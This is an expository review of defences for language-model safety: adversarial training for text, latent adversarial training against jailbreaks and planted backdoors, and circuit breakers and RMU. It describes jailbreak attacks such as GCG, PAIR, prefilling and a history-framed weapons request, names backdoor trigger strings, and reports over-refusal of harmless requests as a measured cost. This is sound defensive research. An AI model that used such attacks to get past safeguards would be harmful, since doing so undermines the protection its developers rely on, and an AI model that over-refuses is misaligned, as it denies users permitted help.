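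In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) give three reasons why readable perturbations are harder to make for text than for images. Words are discrete, the altered sentence has to remain plausible, and its correct label has to stay the same. Changing "good" to "bad" is a small edit, but it reverses the meaning of a review. Their method moves embeddings only towards nearby words and ignores the smallest changes, so it alters only a few words in each sentence.

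In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) had already restricted perturbations to directions that lead to existing words. This lets researchers translate a perturbed sentence back into real text, and performance on the tasks stayed the same or improved. But the restriction is what makes the perturbations readable, so their readability isn't evidence that the model has learned more meaningful features. In the image experiments, recognisable patterns appeared without such a restriction.

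Only a few studies have examined what adversarially trained text models respond to, and they mostly use small classifiers. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, tested whether a classifier relies on the same words before and after an attack replaces some of them with synonyms. They scored each word's importance using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then measured how closely the word rankings for the original and altered texts matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

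They trained four types of network on four datasets, using texts altered by two attacks. Ordinary adversarial training had no consistent effect on the rankings. In the two older types, an LSTM and a convolutional network, the agreement rose in 10 of 16 comparisons and fell in 3. In the two transformers, BERT and DeBERTa, it rose in only 4 of 16 and fell in 9. The transformer results are probably more relevant to language models.

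Weak adversarial training might explain some of these results, since several of the classifiers gained little robustness, but it can't explain all of them. On a set of news articles, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under one attack from 11.84% to 30.67%, while the agreement between the rankings fell from 0.39 to 0.25. BERT became more robust but relied less consistently on the same words. Chen and Ji's method also trains the classifier to treat a word and its replacement as equally important, and it improved the agreement in every case. Consistency is still a weaker requirement than alignment with people, because a classifier can rely on the same meaningless word every time.

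Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, came closer to comparing models with people. They trained small recurrent classifiers with an attention layer, which gives each word a weight. When they perturbed the attention scores during training, the weights matched the words that people had marked as evidence in film reviews better than they did after ordinary training or training with perturbed embeddings. The best results came from a version designed to exaggerate differences in attention between words, so that design may account for part of the improvement. The comparison also used attention weights, not gradients.

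The same study measured how well attention weights correlated with gradient-based measures of word importance. Perturbing the word embeddings, as in the GPT-2 experiment, raised the correlation on four of six datasets, but on a set of short film reviews it fell from 0.852 to 0.647. Perturbing the attention scores worked better, but the perturbations had to be adversarial. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020), an earlier study by the same researchers, reported a correlation of 0.569 with random perturbations of attention and 0.792 with adversarial ones, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Feather and colleagues found a similar difference for images. But a high correlation only means that two measures of importance agree within the model, and people may disagree with both.

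As Ganz and colleagues did for images, other researchers have asked the reverse question of whether making a language model's reasons more human-like makes it robust. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested models that first select the relevant part of a text and then answer using only that part. Such a model could in principle leave out any misleading text an attacker adds. Selecting text first helped in some cases, but the models did poorly when their selection was sensitive to the position or wording of the added text. Training them on passages that people had marked as relevant did not always help.

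The clearest aligned gradients involving language come from a model that also processes pictures. *CLIPAG* (2023) adversarially trained the image half of CLIP and left the text half unchanged. The aim was to make the gradient of the match between a picture and a sentence show what the sentence describes. People can judge this gradient by eye because it is taken with respect to pixels, but it shows nothing about how the text half would respond to perturbed words.

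A closer counterpart for text seems possible, because a language model can estimate how probable a sentence is and so could fill the role that the diffusion model has for images. Researchers could list the word replacements that a classifier's gradient ranks highest for a given class, then check whether readers or a separate language model rate them as natural for that class. If adversarial training worked as it does for images, the gradient for "positive review" should rank "delightful" above an unrelated word that happens to raise the score. None of the studies above ran this test on an adversarially trained model, and none asked people to judge the gradients of a model that generates text.

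## How does latent adversarial training work, and what does it achieve?

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's activations during training, has made chat models much harder to jailbreak. It has also weakened backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), even when researchers did not use the trigger in training. Other groups have found smaller benefits than the original studies, and sometimes a large loss of ability. Nearly all of this evidence comes from what the models write, so it is still unclear what changed inside them.

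### From the input to the inner layers

People can phrase a harmful request in far more ways than a developer could test, so Casper and colleagues perturb the model's more abstract inner layers instead. Suppose a role-play prompt and a string of odd symbols both work by making the model represent a dangerous request as harmless. A model that withstands that shift in its activations should then resist both prompts, as well as others nobody has written yet. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had already perturbed the inner layers of image classifiers in 2018, and Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger wrote about related proposals in 2019.

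To describe the method, split the model in two at the chosen layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to f(x) instead of x, and the goal is to

**minimise over θ the average, over all pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].**

This version is "untargeted": the attacker tries to make the desired output y less likely and does not care what replaces it.

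The activations f(x) + δ may not correspond to any real input. This helps the attacker reach failures that no known prompt triggers, but the training may also waste computation on activations that could never occur. Casper and colleagues tried to limit this waste by keeping every perturbed value within the range of the unperturbed values in the same batch.

Researchers tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on an image classifier, a text classifier and the chat model Llama-2-7B. They first planted backdoors in each model, then trained it further on clean data without the triggers. In this second stage they used LAT, random perturbations of the activations, or ordinary adversarial training (on pixels for the image model and on embeddings for the other two). They also tested the image classifier against 18 types of attack not used in its training.

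For each method, they plotted the best available trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness and measured the area under the curve. In the image classifier, LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. For backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks.

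The benefits for language were less clear. In the text classifier, LAT's advantage was about 1%. In Llama-2, LAT removed backdoors more effectively than embedding perturbations with one fine-tuning dataset but less effectively with another. Under some settings, all three methods made the backdoors stronger. The researchers also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training. Its results depended heavily on the choice of layer, and there was no principled way to choose ε. The researchers did not test LAT against jailbreaks.

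### Targeted perturbations

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker a more specific goal. In their targeted version, each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

**choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.**

An untargeted attacker can succeed by making the model produce nonsense instead of a refusal, and learning to resist that may not help much against a jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on Llama-3-8B. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT, or slightly worse, against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling. But it did less damage to the model's general ability.

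A training step begins with the attack. The program runs the model on a harmful request and uses PGD to find a perturbation for the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B it perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own L2 bound, because spreading the attack over several layers usually worked better than using one. It changes the activations only at the positions of the request, not those of the answer. The attacker's loss has two parts, one for each answer:

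**L_attack = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal)).**

The program then keeps the perturbation in place and updates the model's weights to reduce the opposite loss:

**L_defence = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer)).**

As a simplified example, treat each answer as a single event. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.05. The defence loss is then only 0.16, so training on the plain request would teach the model very little. If the perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss rises to 2.81, which gives the model much more to correct even though it usually refuses the request without the perturbation.

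Training on this loss alone could produce a model that refuses everything, so each update also includes a loss on ordinary conversations, with no perturbation. For Llama-2, this second loss trained the model to reproduce good answers. For Llama-3, it penalised any difference between the trained model's predictions and the original model's, which better preserved the abilities of Llama-3, the more capable model.

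### Perturbing only the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues developed their embedding perturbations at about the same time. In the formula, f is then just the embedding table, and g is the rest of the model. Their training also makes a refusal more likely and a chosen harmful answer less likely, and it includes ordinary conversations to preserve the model's abilities. A second version doesn't need these conversations because its loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

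The perturbations seem to be essential, because fine-tuning the small chat model Gemma on the same refusals without an attack made it no more robust. Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the loss under GCG, an attack that searches for real tokens. However, the reported p-value (0.0075) suggests that this comparison included only four models.

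Fu and Wang suggest why this transfer to real text may be better in some models than in others. In their simplified transformer, the limit on error under attack depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If the matrix stretches one direction tenfold, a perturbation of size ε in the embeddings covers an input change of only ε/10 in that direction. According to their theory, the singular values should be neither very large nor very small. They added a penalty on the variance of these values to the training of six real models, and got a better balance between ability and robustness to six jailbreak attacks.

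Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that training can teach a model to refuse based on the wrong cue. The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands, such as "Give instructions". In conversation, their own models tended to refuse commands in this style and accept polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. An earlier model, trained with R2D2 on adversarial suffixes found by searching through tokens, did the same. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded question about making a bomb. A test made up of commands would overstate how well such a model recognises harm.

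### Jailbreak results

Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training with perturbations of both the embeddings and the deeper layers. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The first six rows are attack success rates, measured with an automatic judge called StrongReject. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

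| Test | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Benign requests answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

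The combined method has the lowest attack success rate in every row, though it lowers the MMLU score by 2.5 percentage points. Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on five of the six attacks. The success rate of prefilling, for example, falls from 48.8% to 13.5% with refusal training, and to 6.8% when perturbations are added. The exception is PAIR, which refusal training made more successful and only the perturbations made less so. No Llama-3 model was trained with embedding perturbations alone, so we can't tell from these figures how much the deeper perturbations add. The Llama-2 experiments did include that comparison, and adding LAT gave the best average robustness.

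The success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 8.9% with the StrongReject judge and 54.0% with the HarmBench judge. The ranking of the training methods was much the same under both judges.

LAT also takes much less compute than R2D2. On Llama-2, the combined method did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times less GPU time. Perturbing only the embeddings took about as much compute as the combined method, so the reduction comes from avoiding the token search, not from working in deeper layers. The trained Llama-3 was still not secure. In a manual attack, the researchers got it to explain how to make a weapon by presenting the request as a question about history.

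### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Backdoors are a harder test because ordinary safety training may never activate the behaviour it is supposed to remove. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models, each with one backdoor planted by Rando and colleagues. When a prompt contained a secret keyword, the model complied with harmful requests.

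The team tried to remove the backdoors with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. They used pairs of harmless and harmful answers from a public dataset, with no triggers or samples of the backdoored behaviour. In the LAT version, the attacker perturbed four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and the model had to learn to prefer the harmless one anyway.

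A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The table shows four of the five backdoors. The last column gives the score of the LAT-trained model when the trigger is absent.

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
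| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone helped little with some triggers, and it made the fifth backdoor ("CalatheaOrnata") stronger. Adding LAT greatly improved the answers in all five models and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point. A second experiment included a human team's approximate guesses at the triggers. With these guesses, the fifth model still scored −12.74 after DPO alone, but 2.43 after DPO with LAT.

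LAT does not seem to fully solve the problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised, although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it does. In all four models in the table, the trigger still lowers the safety score by between 1.1 and 3.9 points after LAT. Targeted LAT also requires developers to know roughly what kind of bad behaviour to look for. If they don't, they have to use untargeted LAT, which had mixed results on backdoors in Llama-2.

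Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning mostly hides a language model's abilities without removing them. These experiments partly tested whether LAT would remove the circuits behind the bad behaviour, as the team hoped. The team writes that the results "support but do not yet confirm" this hypothesis. They didn't examine the circuits, and in a separate experiment their models quickly relearned some of the knowledge that training had suppressed. Abbas and colleagues have since studied how LAT-trained models represent refusal.

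### Independent tests

*MixAT* (2025) tested LAT and embedding perturbations on three chat models, using 40 requests from HarmBench and seven types of prompt, including the plain request. It also counted how many requests succeeded with at least one of the seven prompt types, since a real attacker can try several. The "harmless requests" in the table come from XSTest, a set of 250 questions that a model may wrongly refuse. All figures are percentages.

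| Model | Training | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 60.8 |
| | Embedding perturbations | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 | 58.0 |
| | LAT, published model | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 | 58.3 |
| | LAT, retrained | 37.5 | 17.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 82.5 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.7 |
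| | Embedding perturbations | 72.5 | 5.0 | 92.5 | 52.4 | 76.5 |
| | LAT, retrained | 42.5 | 27.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 72.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 |
| | Embedding perturbations | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| | LAT, retrained | 85.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 | 55.4 |

LAT clearly helped Llama-3 and Qwen, but for 40% to 75% of the requests, at least one attack still succeeded. On Zephyr, it offered almost no protection against someone who tries every attack. With a different setting, at least one attack succeeded for only 52.5% of the requests, but the model's MMLU score fell to 22.9%, no better than guessing among four options. The researchers used the public code but could not reproduce the robustness of the published Llama-3 model. The published model also refused more than a third of the XSTest questions, although it had answered almost all the benign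 requests in the original study. XSTest's harmless questions sound dangerous, which probably makes them a stricter test.

The ranking of methods can also change between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr trained with embedding perturbations and 40% against the R2D2 version. *MixAT* tested the published models and reported 42.5% and 7.5%, respectively.

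The same researchers' method first rewrites each harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. It lowered the share of requests that succeeded with at least one attack to 25% on Llama-3 and 15% on Qwen. Both models then answered only about 40% of the harmless questions, so part of this robustness is a greater tendency to refuse. But the improvement suggests that small perturbations around a plainly worded request miss many of the ways to rephrase it. This is evidence against the hope that perturbations, at least those confined to the embeddings, can substitute for prompts nobody has thought of.

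In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used LAT as a baseline for a defence that adjusts sparse autoencoder features while the model is running. They trained four models with LAT and tested them on 12 jailbreaks. Each cell in the table shows the score out of 100 before and after LAT. The safety score falls as jailbreaks get more harmful answers.

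| Model | Safety | Following instructions | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers in two models but left them poor at following ordinary instructions. Fluency was scored on answers to plain harmful requests, so Llama-3.1 seems to have replaced many clear refusals with garbled text. Qwen gained less safety but lost very little. It was safer and more useful after LAT than with the autoencoder method, when that method was limited to lowering each ability score by at most 10 points.

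The damage may come partly from the settings. Assogba and colleagues describe using the same perturbation bound (6.0) and number of steps for all four models, although a given bound can be mild for one model and severe for another. The objective they give also has no term for ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues included one to preserve ability, and they searched for a suitable bound in every experiment. With careful tuning, LAT would probably have done less harm, but good settings seem hard to find, judging by both independent studies.

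### How the setting differs from image training

A chat model has already learned its features from ordinary text when LAT begins, whereas the robust image classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues examined learned theirs during adversarial training. LAT is also short. *MixAT* reports retraining Llama-3-8B with LAT in 100 steps, which took less than an hour and a half on one GPU.

The attacks also cover far fewer inputs. In image training, the attacker perturbs every picture, which discourages fragile patterns for every class. In targeted LAT, the attacker perturbs the model's activations only on harmful requests, or on prompts that elicit another behaviour the developers want to remove. On ordinary conversations, the Llama-3 version penalises any change in the model's predictions, so training puts little pressure on the model to change the features it uses for, say, cooking or arithmetic.

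The position of the perturbation also matters, because altered pixels pass through every layer of an image classifier, while the layers before a latent perturbation process only normal inputs. In the ImageNet experiment of Casper and colleagues, the perturbation came after all the convolutional layers, which detect edges, textures and shapes, so those layers processed only unperturbed images during LAT. The LAT stage was also just a single pass through the training data. Even this image model may therefore lack the recognisable gradients of a classifier trained on perturbed pixels, but the researchers did not check.

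Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment is closer to the image setting because it applied the attack to general web text, not just harmful requests. But that model, too, had already learned its features through ordinary training.

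## How do circuit breakers reroute representations?

Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning that moves a language model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions, so that the model produces a refusal or nonsense instead of a harmful answer. In the original tests, they reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by about 90%, with very little loss of ability. The training requires the activations to move, but it doesn't require the information in them to be removed. Unlike the adversarial training of image classifiers, it involves no simulated attacker.

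### Targeting harmful output instead of attacks

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can usually still produce the harmful answer if a prompt gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues address this by disrupting the activations that accompany harmful output. They argue that these activations don't depend on which attack produced them. If so, the defence can be trained on harmful answers without any examples of attacks. It also has many chances to interrupt an answer, because the model writes one token at a time.

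The name refers to the electrical safety device, not to the circuits that researchers trace inside a network.

### The training procedure

Zou and colleagues call their main version representation rerouting. It keeps one copy of a chat model frozen as a reference and trains a second copy by adjusting its adapters, small sets of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the adapters were in layers 0 to 20, and the training loss used the activations at layers 10 and 20.

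The training text comes in two sets. The "circuit breaker set" contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The researchers removed examples that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, which they used for testing. The "retain set" contains ordinary conversations and the harmless questions from XSTest.

Llama-3 already refuses many requests, so its activations on a harmful request may not be the ones that lead to a harmful answer. The researchers therefore included harmful answers in the training data without the requests that prompted them. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse.

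At each step, the program runs both copies on text from both sets. Write h for the original model's activation on a piece of harmful text and h′ for the adapted model's activation on the same text. Write r and r′ for the two activations on harmless text. The program adjusts the adapters to

**minimise c_s · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c_r · ‖r − r′‖₂.**

The first term is positive while h′ points partly in the direction of h. It reaches zero when the two are at right angles, and because of the cut-off, turning h′ further doesn't lower it. The second term is the distance between the two activations on harmless text, so it penalises any change there.

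The weights c_s and c_r change during training. At step t out of T, they are

**c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T.**

Llama-3 trained for 150 steps with α = 10, so the weight on harmful text fell from 10 to 5 while the weight on harmless text rose from 0 to 5. Halfway through, the weights were 7.5 and 2.5. If the cosine on harmful text was then 0.6 and the harmless activation had moved from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), a distance of 0.5, the loss would be 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. The training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

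### Why zero loss does not mean erasure

Suppose the original activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4). If the adapted model changes it to (5, 0), the cosine between the two is 0.6, so the loss is 0.6. If it changes the activation to (4, −3), the cosine is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0, so the loss is also 0.

Suppose the adapted model turns one harmful sentence's activation by 90 degrees, from (3, 4) to (4, −3), and applies the same rotation to a second harmful sentence's activation, from (4, 3) to (3, −4). The loss is zero for both, and the new activations are exactly as similar to each other as the old ones were (a cosine of 0.96). The rotation preserves all the information that distinguished the sentences, and reversing it would recover the original activations. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions and therefore far more room for such rotations.

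This shows only that the loss allows circuit breakers to preserve the information, not that real ones do. The rerouting can still block a harmful answer, because the later layers learned to work with activations in their original directions. The layers after layer 20 had no adapters, so their weights are unchanged, and they may still be able to produce harmful answers if given suitable activations.

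The loss also doesn't constrain the new activation's length, so (40, −30) and (4, −3) give the same loss. Nor does it keep harmful activations away from harmless ones. If some harmless sentence already has the activation (4, −3), the harmful sentence's activation can move there too without increasing the loss.

### The earlier method, RMU

Representation rerouting developed from a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it along with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for such knowledge. RMU chooses a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. On dangerous text it then minimises

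**‖h′ − c · u‖²,**

where c is a large number. As in rerouting, a second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

If u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 20, the RMU target is (16, 12) for every dangerous sentence. An activation of (3, 4) has an RMU loss of 13² + 8² = 233. Moving it to (4, −3) would reduce the rerouting loss to zero but raise the RMU loss to 369. RMU is also closer to erasure in theory, because activations that all reached the target would be identical at that layer.

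In Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing gives 25%) and lowered the MMLU score by only one point. Linear probes on the model's activations did little better than chance at recovering the answers. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The researchers suggest that RMU may hide knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers.

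Other studies support this caution. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) found that the model's activations on dangerous prompts change abruptly and become much larger at layer 8, where the training acted. The model in effect adds a large random vector there, which accounts for a significant part, though not all, of the method's effect. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed theoretically that pushing activations towards a random vector makes the model less confident about the next token, which would explain the nonsense it produces. The paper also found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU mostly changes activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and that such changes are easy to reverse.

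Zou and colleagues tried replacing their loss with RMU's. Training failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral, the RMU loss gave a lower attack success rate than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%, averaged over six tests), but the model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10 (7.1 against 7.5).

### How the objective differs from adversarial training

Representation rerouting trains only on a fixed collection of text. Unlike adversarial training on pixels or activations, it has no inner loop that searches for a damaging perturbation, and no bound on perturbation size.

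The methods also have different training objectives. A robust image classifier has to give the same answer for a picture and for every slightly altered version of it, which is a form of invariance. The rerouting loss compares two models on the same input and penalises similarity between them. It never compares two versions of an input, and nothing in it ensures that the rerouting still happens when someone rewords a request, so this has to come from generalisation.

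The loss discourages change on harmless text, much as the Llama-3 version of LAT does. Zou and colleagues note that their method would not stop an attack that only makes a model mislabel a picture, because no label is harmful in itself.

### Results

The table shows attack success rates in per cent for seven of the ten tests, followed by the average of all ten and two measures of ability. R2D2 is the earlier model trained against GCG. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the beginning of the answer.

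| Test | Mistral, original | R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translated requests | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
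| Perturbed activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six ability tests | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers on GCG, the attack it was trained against, but much worse on PAIR and prefilling. This fits the argument that training on harmful answers generalises better than training on one attack. Circuit breakers' advantage on prefilling is particularly strong evidence for this, because the model has to stop an answer that has already begun.

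Circuit breakers also worked in a model that accepts images. When images were altered with PGD to make the model comply with harmful requests, circuit breakers reduced its compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. The researchers froze the part of the model that processes images and trained only the language model behind it, so the protection can't come from more robust visual features like those that adversarially trained classifiers learn.

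Circuit breakers made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 such requests from real conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later found that the original evaluation had overestimated the models' worst-case robustness.

### What changes inside the model

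Zou and colleagues observed the rerouting by giving the original and adapted copies of a model the beginning of a harmful answer and comparing their activations token by token. In Llama-3, the activations at layer 5 barely changed. From layer 10 onward, the first layer used in the loss, the cosine similarity between the two copies' activations fell sharply while the models were still processing the supplied text. Training could also have changed layer 5, which had adapters, so the adapted model probably detects harmful text using features that its early layers already contained.

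The activations also often became much longer, although the loss doesn't require this. RMU is designed to enlarge activations, so the two methods may disrupt later layers in a similar way. When Mistral was given a slightly altered prompt, the change began only once the model was generating its own text. The cosines then fell only a little, while the lengths in later layers increased greatly, so a change of direction may not be the whole mechanism. These observations come from only a few prompts and don't show what the rerouted activations represent.

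Another experiment suggests that much of the protection doesn't require changing the representations. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise harmful text from the original model's activations and stopped the answer as soon as it flagged a token. Across five tests, this lowered the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 14.3% in Mistral and from 32.6% to 6.8% in Llama-3. Rerouting lowered the rates to 11.2% and 3.1%, respectively. However, the classifier had an easier test because the attacks were not designed to evade it.

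### Dependence on the training examples

Zou and colleagues tested how much the choice of harmful examples matters by splitting their examples into six categories of harm and training a separate version of Llama-3 on each. Each version resisted requests from its own category well. Its resistance to other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training examples, and a broad category such as illegal activities gave wider protection than a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category. In Llama-3 at least, the training seems to reroute representations of the kinds of harmful text in its examples, and of similar kinds, rather than disrupt one general process behind all harmful output.

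How far circuit breakers move representations also depends on the form of the text. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) rewrote 159 HarmBench behaviours with random capital letters or in other languages. For each behaviour, they found the version whose activations the defence moved least and divided that movement by the movement for the plain text. A ratio of 1 would mean that the defence moved both equally. For circuit breakers, the ratio averaged 0.63 when measured by distance and 0.49 when measured by direction, so some reformatted texts moved only about half as far as the originals.

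Context can have a similar effect. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* that the circuit-broken Llama-3 clearly separates its two training sets but may represent the same harmful text as harmful or benign depending on the preceding conversation. The activations behind harmful output therefore depend more on the input than the original argument assumes.

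The harmless examples matter just as much, as Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. They tested the published circuit-breaker models and retrained both circuit breakers and RMU on their own data. The table also includes their own method, RepBend. Attack success is averaged over eight tests and ability over eight others. The "harmless requests" come from WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful.

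| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 60.6 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| | RMU | 16.2 | 90.4 | 47.3 |
| | Circuit breakers, published | 11.7 | 82.0 | 58.9 |
| | Circuit breakers, retrained | 19.2 | 97.6 | 59.0 |
| | RepBend | 3.2 | 93.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 34.0 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| | RMU | 10.8 | 72.4 | 54.8 |
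| | Circuit breakers, published | 8.0 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| | Circuit breakers, retrained | 8.6 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| | RepBend | 3.1 | 89.2 | 65.9 |

The comparison confirms that circuit breakers preserve ability well, while RMU lowers scores by about 12 points in both models. But the published Llama-3 model answered only 52.4% of the harmless requests. It did as well as the original model on XSTest, which is unsurprising because those questions were in its retain set. The retrained version did much better on the WildJailbreak requests, and its training data included other prompts from the same dataset. The retain loss seems to preserve behavior mainly on the kinds of text that developers include in the retain set.

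### Successors

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *X-Boundary* that circuit breakers trained on longer conversations also displaced the activations for many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about the health effects of a drug. On one set of harmless requests, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 8% to 36%. The paper's method adds a third loss term that pushes the model's activations for refusals to be at right angles to its activations for these borderline requests. This brought the refusal rate back to 8% with almost the same resistance to attacks.

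RepBend replaces the cosine with a distance, so training keeps rewarding changes that move harmful activations further away. It also encourages the activations for different harmful requests to resemble one another, which should lead to a uniform refusal. In the comparison above, it resisted attacks better than circuit breakers. But Simko and colleagues point out that RepBend is harder to train because a distance can grow without limit, whereas the cosine loss stops at zero. In their tests, the published RepBend version of Llama-3 scored 49.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 75.4% for both the original model and the circuit-breaker version.

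Simko and colleagues also wanted harmful activations to be far from harmless ones, which neither of the other two losses requires. Their "triplet" loss pulls each harmful activation towards the average of the new harmful activations and away from its own original position. It also pushes harmless activations away from that average. One version combines rerouting with latent adversarial training by bringing back a simulated attacker, a small network inserted at a random layer and trained to make harmful answers more likely.

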